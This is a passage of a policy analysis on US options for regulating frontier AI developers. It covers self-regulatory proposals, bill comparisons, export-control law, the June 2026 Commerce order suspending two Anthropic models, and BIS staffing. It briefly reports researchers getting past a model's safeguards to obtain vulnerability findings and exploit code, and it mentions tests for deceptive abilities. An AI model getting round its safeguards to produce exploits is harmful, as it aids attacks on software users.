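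Mark Thomas proposed a version for AI in the online magazine Lawfare in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June under the name FARO. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator under the SEC. The White House was reviewing the plan.

Under the Google proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States. They found that much of the design was unsettled, including how to fund the body and whether companies would have to give it access to their models. They write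 that evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time.

Thomas filled in many of these details in July. Any company that maintains a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more would have to join, though foreign firms would have no vote. The organisation's technical staff would draft rules, and a separate enforcement staff would audit developers and test their models, including those for internal use. A board with a majority of independent members would approve the rules. The government supervisor would then have to approve them, partly because the Constitution limits the power Congress can give to private bodies.

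The supervisor would also control the membership threshold, since established companies would be tempted to set it to their own advantage. The organisation could impose lighter penalties and block the deployment of a model that failed its tests, while the supervisor would handle major violations and could suspend a model already in use. Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI's testing staff and place it inside Commerce but separate from NIST. He thinks the SEC has experience overseeing such organisations but too little technical knowledge and too few security clearances to judge cyber and biological threats.

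His funding plan involves chips more directly than anything else in this group of proposals. Companies that provide compute would pay a levy, set as a percentage of compute spending, and pass the cost on to their customers. A provider that rented out the 120,000-chip site all year at $2 per chip-hour would take in about $2.1 billion. A 1% levy would raise $21 million, enough to pay about 20 engineers at the $1 million a year that Thomas uses as a benchmark.

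Whoever collects the levy would have to find out how much compute each provider sells. This would give the organisation a rough picture of the market, but not a record of who trained which models. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider to pay the levy, so the law would have to treat the developer as its own provider.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who sets standards | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Who pays |
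|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Energy Department | No deployment without compliance | Presumably the department |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for bigger companies | Under secretary; IVOs propose their own methods | Outside auditors and licensed IVOs | Secretary of Commerce | Developers hire auditors and IVOs; fees cover registration |
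| ARI blueprint | Developers at 10^26 FLOP with $100 million a year in training costs | Government regulator | Government examiners, later also private verifiers | Senior official for 72 hours, then a court | Government; developers pay for private examinations |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with high AI revenue or research spending | Duties in the statute; developers write safety plans | Developers and registered evaluators | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Developers, possibly including evaluators' pay |
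| Thomas | Companies with a model at 10^26 FLOP or more | Self-regulatory organisation, with the supervisor's approval | The organisation's staff | The organisation before deployment, the supervisor afterwards | Levy on compute providers |
| Google and Hassabis | Frontier AI companies | Industry-funded body under federal supervision | The same body, before release | Review eventually becomes a condition of deployment | Industry |

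### The case against a central regulator

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed an alternative to a single regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He doubts that one agency could keep up with a technology that changes so quickly and has so many uses. Under his proposal, the government would license several private bodies to publish standards and certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it stopped meeting the standards, and a private body could lose its licence if it overlooked violations.

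Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, has objected to creating a large new bureaucracy. That description fits the cabinet department in the Sanders-Casar bill. The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal programme, which would add an office to an existing department, and against ARI's regulator, which would examine a handful of companies.

Ball's argument is harder to answer, because the government does struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. Thomas makes the related point that Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency pay engineers $1 million a year and skip the usual rulemaking procedure, but has never given a direct regulator such freedom, though it has repeatedly created self-regulatory organisations that have it.

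Developers choose their private verifiers, so a verifier that wants more business has a reason to be lenient. Its risk of losing its licence is remote if the failures it misses are rare. ARI adds that no healthy market of verifiers exists yet, so a law that relied on them would begin with little real checking. ARI proposes that the government choose a second verifier in each field and repeat some of the work itself, which would make leniency easier to detect.

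The FRONTIER Act would shield a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. ARI would allow some protection while the government is examining the same developer, but not once the public depends on the IVO's work. ARI's rule seems sounder, because an IVO that cannot be sued for carelessness risks only the loss of its licence.

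Ball's protection for developers attracts companies that fear lawsuits. But a company could not pay the damages from a very large catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to join or to be careful. An opt-in scheme might therefore work well for ordinary misuse but poorly for the dangers that led to these proposals. Addressing those dangers requires someone with the power to compel unwilling developers to take part. The best argument for private bodies is that they can supply expert examiners, and both ARI and Thomas leave room for such bodies under a government authority.

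### What the regulator would know about large training runs

If Congress creates one of these bodies and leaves chip oversight with BIS, the new regulator will have to learn about large training runs from the developers or from BIS.

A regulator could easily identify established developers, since their models are public, but new companies would be harder to find. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors, no product and the 120,000-chip site would pass 10^26 FLOP in 24 days and become a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. But with revenue below $50 million, it would not have to register, publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, no matter how much it spent. If it used the model only internally, it would not have to publish a report either. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the under secretary might not know that the company was covered until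 it reported one. ARI's threshold is based on spending rather than revenue, so it would cover this start-up, but the regulator would still rely on the company to come forward.

BIS could not fill this gap with its present records, which come from exports. The bureau might be able to warn the regulator about an American developer's cluster in Malaysia while knowing nothing about a larger one in Texas. One of the two agencies would need a new power to demand information about domestic clusters, and none of these proposals clearly provides it.

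Where the regulator is housed would affect how easily it could use the information BIS has. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary and the head of BIS would both answer to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order them to cooperate. A programme at the Department of Energy or a body under the SEC would need an agreement between departments. A self-regulatory organisation would raise a further problem, because export records show companies' chip purchases and some of its board members would come from those companies' competitors.

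The same gap matters when the government wants to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with it to continue the forbidden activity. That might include a cloud company that kept running the model after receiving the order. If so, the secretary could cut off a defiant developer's compute without any general power over chips, but only if he knew which data centres to contact.

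### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December 2026, and those already introduced will lapse in January. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June. The draft would also have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The sponsors then split up the draft to avoid sending one bill through as many as eight committees.

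The part on frontier safety became H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. By the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without him.

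State law is one obstacle to an agreement. The original bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised this clause and the bill's lack of a whistleblower channel. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand, which may win over safety groups but would remove much of what companies would gain from a federal law.

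The Hawley-Blumenthal bill will also have to start again in the new Congress. Anthropic's draft was still private when Baker Botts described it in November, and the SAFE AI Act was an outline. The self-regulatory plans need a statute to make membership compulsory, though Thomas argues the president could first sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so four Republicans would have to join them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to do the same. Wiblin considers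 this unlikely for a strong bill on its own, but sees some signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a power to shut models down could win majorities that large. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring also sees openings in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Congress may give BIS more chip controls to enforce before it decides whether to create a regulator for AI developers. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress was trying to finish in December.

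## What export-control law can reach, and what a new statute would have to grant

BIS gets its power over chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which it applies through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act covers exports, so BIS needs some foreign connection before it can act, and a training run in Texas may not have one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stretched the Act further than before by using an export-control letter to restrict two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

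### What the Act covers

Under the Act, which is in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president controls the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction. A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes who uses an item or what it is used for within one foreign country. Items include goods, software and technology.

The regulations also cover "deemed exports." If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. This rule does not apply to releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

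ECRA also covers some things that Americans do even if they ship nothing. They need a licence to support the development of missiles or of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the president can regulate their work for foreign military and intelligence services. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the regulations define support very broadly, to include any contract, service or job that a person knows may assist the forbidden use. A cloud company in Texas that knowingly trained a model for a foreign missile programme would therefore need a licence, even if its chips stayed in Texas. Because the rule requires knowledge, it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model that somebody might later misuse.

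According to the U.S. Code, the government may use all these powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" that the Act lists. These include denying military advantages to other countries, preventing the spread of weapons, and hindering terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure. Some of them overlap with AI safety, which also includes preventing models from helping people attack power grids. But none concerns accidents or systems that escape their developers' control.

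The table applies these rules to the chips and training runs discussed so far.

| Situation | Can BIS control it under ECRA? |
|---|---|
| An American company sells advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia | Yes, because the sale is an export |
| It sells 120,000 chips to a site in Texas | No, unless it knows the buyer will send them abroad |
| An American developer trains a model in Texas with American staff | Not plainly, because nothing leaves the country and no foreign national receives technology |
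| A foreign engineer at the Texas site handles the model's weights | Possibly, if BIS controls the weights as technology |
| The developer knowingly trains a model for a foreign missile programme | Yes, as support for a weapons project |
| A customer abroad sends prompts to the finished model | Disputed since June 2026 |
| The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download | Generally not, because the EAR exclude published software |

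The last row shows a problem with using export controls for safety. Export-control law is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights, which is the hardest kind of release to undo. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights.

BIS also has powers to investigate, but they serve the same purposes. The U.S. Code allows it to demand the information it needs to carry out the Act, and to inspect or seize items subject to its controls. It could plausibly require chipmakers to report their American customers, on the grounds that a chip sold in Texas may end up in China. A domestic chip registry could start that way. BIS would have a much harder time arguing that it needs to know how a developer plans to test a model for deception.

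### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

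At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

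Commerce relaxed the order two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, which also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the terms again.

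On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

The order applied only to two finished models. In the 18 days before Commerce withdrew it, the 120,000-chip site could have performed about 7.5 × 10^25 operations on a new, more capable model, and the order would not have affected that work.

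### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by writing to a single company. However, the text published by FindLaw limits this power to technologies the government has identified under the preceding subsection, which calls for an interagency process and a public comment period. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process before he sent the letter.

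The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick named China and Russia. His order, however, covered foreign nationals from every country. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Its Canadian staff had no apparent connection to Russian military intelligence. The government's best answer is that Anthropic could not reliably tell who was behind an account, so only a ban on all foreign users would keep spies out.

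A bigger question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When a user in Toronto sends a prompt, the answer crosses the border but the model stays on servers in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, calls Commerce's position new in two ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

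In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on access to it. Weights fit export-control law best because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration briefly put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule. Controlling the weights would not have stopped ordinary use of the model, because users never receive them. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers whom the company might need to fix the safeguards.

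The models' outputs are a more promising basis. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could qualify. But Lutnick's order named the models rather than any type of answer, so it also stopped foreign students from asking for help with essays.

The remaining question is whether access to a model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access amounts to handing over the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of answers, but finds it unconvincing. Giving a foreign national in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, is not a deemed export under the EAR, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. BIS also explained in 2016 that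 potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

Congress seems to have shared this view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The claim that access alone is an export looks weak, though Rozenshtein thought the overall legal theory was at least plausible on its face.

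The customer who sued also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress protected in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute for economic sanctions. ECRA generally forbids BIS to control anything that the relevant section of IEEPA protects, so the argument may be stronger than the Harvard essay suggests. The essay treats this protection as missing from export-control law.

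### Whether the letter worked

The letter took a model that officials considered dangerous offline worldwide within hours, and the model was back within three weeks with a better filter. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer defends this approach, arguing that if officials believe foreign users can unlock a model's hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access at once and settle the technical arguments later. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

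In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received no written explanation and that officials had described only one narrow technique, orally. It later reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. These are a company's tests of its own product, but if other models could do the same, the government should have been able to explain why it restricted only this one.

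The four House members put that question to Commerce in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what evidence the department had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade it to lift the order, and who would decide. A company applying for a permit under an ordinary licensing law can usually find most of these answers in the statute.

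Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said BIS had acted on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to CAISI. He added that an is-informed letter, unlike an export licence, does not need sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. He also warned that developers who ignored the voluntary testing framework now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal". His warning turned a power over exports into a threat against developers who stay out of a domestic safety scheme. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

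The order also restricted access by nationality, which is strange for a safety measure because an American criminal could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to work out which of their staff and contractors are foreign nationals, in case this happens again. If developers build the same checks into their products, the next such order will leave a dangerous model available to users in the United States.

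So the letter shows that an executive agency can stop a model quickly if the developer cooperates, but it is weaker evidence that export-control law is a good basis for doing so. BIS had a more orderly option even under the existing rules. Mayer Brown points out that it could publish a temporary entry on its control list, specifying the technical characteristics that make any company's model subject to control.

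### Other security powers

The Defense Production Act comes closer to a domestic power over compute, because it does not depend on exports. The Biden administration based its reporting duty on Section 705, which allows the president to collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. Some Republicans and industry groups objected that the Act is about producing things, not restricting them. The Institute for Law & AI considered this objection weak, but acknowledged that requiring companies to report indefinitely was unusual.

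Other parts of the Act could in theory do more. The president can direct companies to put certain contracts first and can allocate scarce materials and services for national defence. The Institute describes how a president might give chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order companies that do not to work on something else first. It calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the statute. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the Biden administration did not use it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

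The president can also approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust suits. Rival developers could use such an agreement to limit how fast their training runs grow, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of being prosecuted as a cartel. An agreement would not bind a company that refused to sign. The Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so a permanent regulator would need more lasting legal authority.

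The Defense Department can also influence developers as a customer. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excludes a company from defence business. Rozenshtein calls the legal basis dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in June. The company could still train and release new models, but the designation affected how people interpreted the June letter. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Whether or not that was true, the letter contained no standard that Commerce could use to show it would have treated another developer the same way.

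### How courts read broad grants of power

If Congress passed a one-sentence statute instructing a new agency to take whatever steps are necessary to make AI safe, courts would probably not let the agency do much under it.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine and held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general clause in the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. A rule that required permission for every frontier training run would affect companies worth trillions of dollars and a technology that much of the economy uses, so a developer would argue that Congress must have explicitly authorised it.

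*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller questions too. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They still give weight to an interpretation that an agency has held consistently from the start. That would hurt Commerce in a dispute over model access, because it changed its position in 2026.

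Suppose a new law requires a licence for "a training run above 10^26 operations" but does not define a training run. A developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, pauses for a month, and then uses another 4 × 10^25 to teach the same model to solve harder problems. The regulator considers this one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, while the developer considers it two runs that need no licence. After *Loper Bright*, the regulator cannot count on a court to accept its reading just because it is reasonable. Congress can avoid the problem by defining the term itself or by expressly giving the regulator the power to define it. If the regulator has that power, a court would check only whether it had stayed within it and given good reasons.

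Judges tend to defer more to the executive on national security and foreign affairs, so they may accept a looser reading of ECRA from BIS than they would accept from a civilian regulator interpreting its own statute. Congress therefore has reason to write the new law carefully, and presidents may be tempted to keep relying on ECRA.

### What the statute would have to contain

A new statute would need a domestic trigger, an event inside the United States that brings a company under the law even if it never exports anything. Congress could set a threshold for the number of chips a company buys, the capacity of a cluster it operates, or the number of operations in a training run it starts. The regulator would get the most warning from a trigger based on purchases and the least from one based on training runs. Congress should also say expressly that the regulator may raise or lower the threshold,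 because a court might not infer that power.

A licensing law also needs a standard for refusal. ECRA's standard for weapons is clear, since Commerce must refuse permission for any activity that would make "a material contribution" to one of the weapons or other projects on the statute's list. That works because engineers know what a missile part is for. A new model's abilities are uncertain before training, so a similar test would let through almost every run or almost none, depending on who had the burden of proof. A more practical standard would let the regulator refuse a licence unless the developer proves that its precautions are adequate. The same conditions should apply to every developer above the threshold, which would make it harder for the government to punish a company it dislikes.

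To check these precautions, inspectors need a right to enter data centres and offices, examine records and test unfinished models. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that federal workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Congress should therefore specify who can issue a warrant and what the regulator has to show to get one. It could allow routine visits under a general inspection plan. Otherwise, the regulator might need evidence of wrongdoing, such as a hidden training run, before it could inspect each site.

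The June episode is a useful guide to emergency orders. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, so the dispute was mostly about procedure. An official should be able to stop a model or a training run immediately, but should have to give the company written reasons, with secret evidence under seal if necessary. The order should state what the company must do to have it lifted, and should expire after a fixed time unless the regulator renews it. The official should also be able to stop only the dangerous part, which in June might have meant blocking certain cybersecurity requests while leaving the rest of Fable 5 available. The order should apply to all users who pose the risk, regardless of nationality.

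Companies will want to appeal, and a slow appeal can be as damaging as a refusal. If the 120,000-chip site stood idle for 30 days, it would lose about $173 million at $2 per chip-hour, though in practice the owner would use the chips for something else. Congress should therefore name a court, set a deadline for its decision, and say whether an order remains in force during the appeal. Emergency orders probably should remain in force, because a court can compensate a company for lost time but cannot undo a release of dangerous weights. That also implies a right to compensation if the regulator acted without good reason, since the government would otherwise have little incentive to pay.

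Finally, Congress has to divide power between the regulator and BIS. The simplest division gives exports to BIS and domestic training to the regulator, but several activities fall under both. A foreign engineer working on a training run in Texas may receive controlled technology, and a model that the regulator has approved for release will have users abroad. If BIS could still send an is-informed letter whenever it disagreed with the regulator, the regulator's licence would give developers little security. Without that power, the government might be unable to act when the regulator overlooked a threat from a foreign intelligence service. One solution would be to let BIS restrict foreign access to an approved model only if it has specific evidence about a foreign user or country and notifies the regulator first.

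The statute must also deal with a developer that loses its licence at home and trains in Malaysia instead. BIS would have to justify blocking the chip exports under ECRA's objectives, which do not include enforcing American safety rules. Congress could add that objective, or it could require American companies to hold a training licence wherever they operate, much as ECRA already restricts Americans anywhere from helping to build certain weapons. The second option is better because it would also cover training on chips that the company had shipped abroad before losing its licence.

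## Staff, budgets and technical expertise

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has several hundred employees and classified computer systems. But it has had trouble keeping its licensing staff, and most of the people it now wants to hire are criminal investigators. A new regulator could hire specifically for safety work, but it would have to build a staff before it could make any decisions.

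### Eleven years of uneven growth

*Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. Its appropriation roughly doubled over that time, or grew by about half after inflation. More than half of the 182 new positions went to an office that keeps foreign adversaries' technology out of American communications networks and vehicles. Export enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247.

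Export Administration, the unit that reviews licence applications and writes the rules, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The applications it processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 per position to about 174. The load on licensing officers is heavier because some of the unit's staff do other work.

GAO mainly criticized BIS for having no long-term workforce plan. The bureau last made one in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials could not tell the auditors whether anyone had used it since, because the employees involved had left. BIS produced a new estimate of its staffing needs in 2024 but did not give GAO the underlying model.

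The auditors also found problems in how BIS works with the departments that review its licences. BIS keeps background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few officials at Defense and Energy can open. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying an application just to start the formal dispute process, which would give them more information. Defense officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the departments had agreed on. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from only five, and that those conditions were redundant or did not apply to the transaction.

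A licence for a training run would consist largely of conditions. If BIS issued these licences with advice from safety specialists outside the bureau, the specialists would need to know that BIS would keep the conditions they recommended. Commerce agreed with GAO's four recommendations, which included a workforce plan and consultation before changing licence conditions. In December 2025 Commerce told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO lists all four as open.

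### The request for 2027

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Accounts of the request disagree about how many positions it would fund. According to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, BIS wants to add 1,077 full-time positions, while Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, reports a request for 1,077 positions without calling them additions.

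The budget itself settles the matter. The White House's *Department of Commerce* (2026), the department's chapter in the 2027 budget, measures staff in full-time equivalents, each of which is one person's work for a year. It gives BIS 497 in 2025, an expected 629 in 2026 and 1,051 in 2027. The 1,077 positions must therefore be the total, since adding that many would leave BIS with about 1,700. The individual increases also fit. Kessler told Congress that enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669, an increase of 370. With 38 engineers and 40 people for tariff investigations, the calculation is

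$$629 + 370 + 38 + 40 = 1{,}077.$$

So BIS is asking for about 450 new positions. Enforcement would receive $179 million of the $215 million increase, and the engineers $11.7 million.

Congress has not yet approved the money. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), a draft dated 12 November, would provide $414 million. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a stopgap law is keeping agencies near their 2026 funding until 11 December, and the Senate had passed none of the twelve annual spending bills by late November.

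The White House budget office is preparing for another stopgap funding law that would last until 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Such laws usually exclude money for new programmes unless Congress makes an exception. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes requested exceptions for missile defence, submarines and the moon programme, among others, but mentions none for BIS. The bureau may therefore have to wait until halfway through the fiscal year to begin the expansion.

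Congress may approve less than the administration wants. For 2026 the administration proposed an increase of $122 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. Congress provided $44 million. The two 2027 bills are much closer to the request, which suggests both parties now take the bureau's workload more seriously.

### Departures and delays

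The best evidence on staff losses is a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, published by Bloomberg Law as *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* and reprinted by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The reporters spoke to more than 20 people, all anonymous, and checked employees' LinkedIn profiles against the agency's website. They found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left within about a year, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's twelve most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025.

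Government personnel data show a similar loss across the whole bureau. BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a drop of 19%, which implies that about 430 remained. To fill 1,077 positions, it would have to hire roughly 650 people. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that it aimed to add 100 by July.

Two people familiar with the data said that BIS processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025 than the year before. The person who defended the bureau blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. These two causes could explain the whole decline. If the bureau received 85% as many applications and processed none during the shutdown, it would have handled

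$$0.85 \times \frac{365-43}{365} \approx 0.75$$

of the previous year's number. So the fall in licences is weak evidence that departures reduced the bureau's capacity, though some exporters may have held back applications because they expected delays.

Waits for licences appear to have lengthened before the shutdown began. In the first half of 2025, members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days for licences to export chips to allies such as Canada and Japan. The bureau's average for all licences in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure comes from an industry survey of particular licences, while the second covers all licences. But Bloomberg also reported that officers had orders to suspend all licence processing early in 2025, and that the pause lasted for months. Kessler told his staff that there had been no pause.

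Several people said that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which his predecessors had rarely done. The bureau handles more than a hundred licences a day. The bureau's defender acknowledged tighter control from the top but denied that it had caused a backlog. If the critics are right, hiring more officers would not shorten the queue much, because their work would still go through one official.

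The conservative site RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic, says that Commerce assigned BIS enforcement agents to guard Lutnick. Commerce confirmed temporary assignments and cited threats against him. Two former officials said three or four agents at a time, out of fewer than 200, had this duty. That would be a small loss of enforcement staff, though the bureau says it has more cases than its agents can handle.

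### What the new employees could do

The 2027 request is designed to catch smugglers. The table compares the new positions with the work that safety oversight would involve.

| Work | People who can do it | New positions in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate illegal chip exports | Criminal investigators | 290 agents and 23 support staff |
| Find leads and help prosecute cases | Analysts | 57 |
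| Assess controlled technology and testify in court | Specialised engineers | 38 |
| Investigate imports for possible tariffs | Industry analysts | 40 |
| Check the chips in an American data centre | Inspectors who understand data-centre hardware | None specifically |
| Judge the plan for a training run | Researchers who have trained large models; security specialists | None specifically |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Model evaluators, biologists, hacking experts | None specifically |

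Some of these skills would transfer. An agent who can trace servers through shell companies in Southeast Asia could learn to find an undeclared cluster in Texas, and a chip engineer could work out what models it could be used to train. But neither could judge whether a developer's test for deception is sound. That requires knowing how models behave during training, how a model might detect that it is being tested, and how much more capable it could become with better tools.

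Even the engineers would mainly serve enforcement. Kessler said they would provide the technical assessments and licensing determinations that enforcement cases rely on. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the bureau did not mention reducing the licence backlog or improving guidance for exporters when it justified the money. Tariff investigations would get $20 million, much more than the engineers. A safety office inside BIS would have to compete with these priorities.

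Hiring investigators also has a financial justification that would not apply to safety staff. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, the commerce secretary told a House subcommittee that the agents would pay for themselves in fines. He has put the return at three to ten times their cost. In 2025 the bureau's penalties totaled $324 million, about three and a half times its enforcement spending, but such income is irregular, and a single settlement with Applied Materials was worth $252 million. A safety examiner who persuades a developer to fix a model before release brings in no money, so a safety regulator needs a budget that does not depend on fines.

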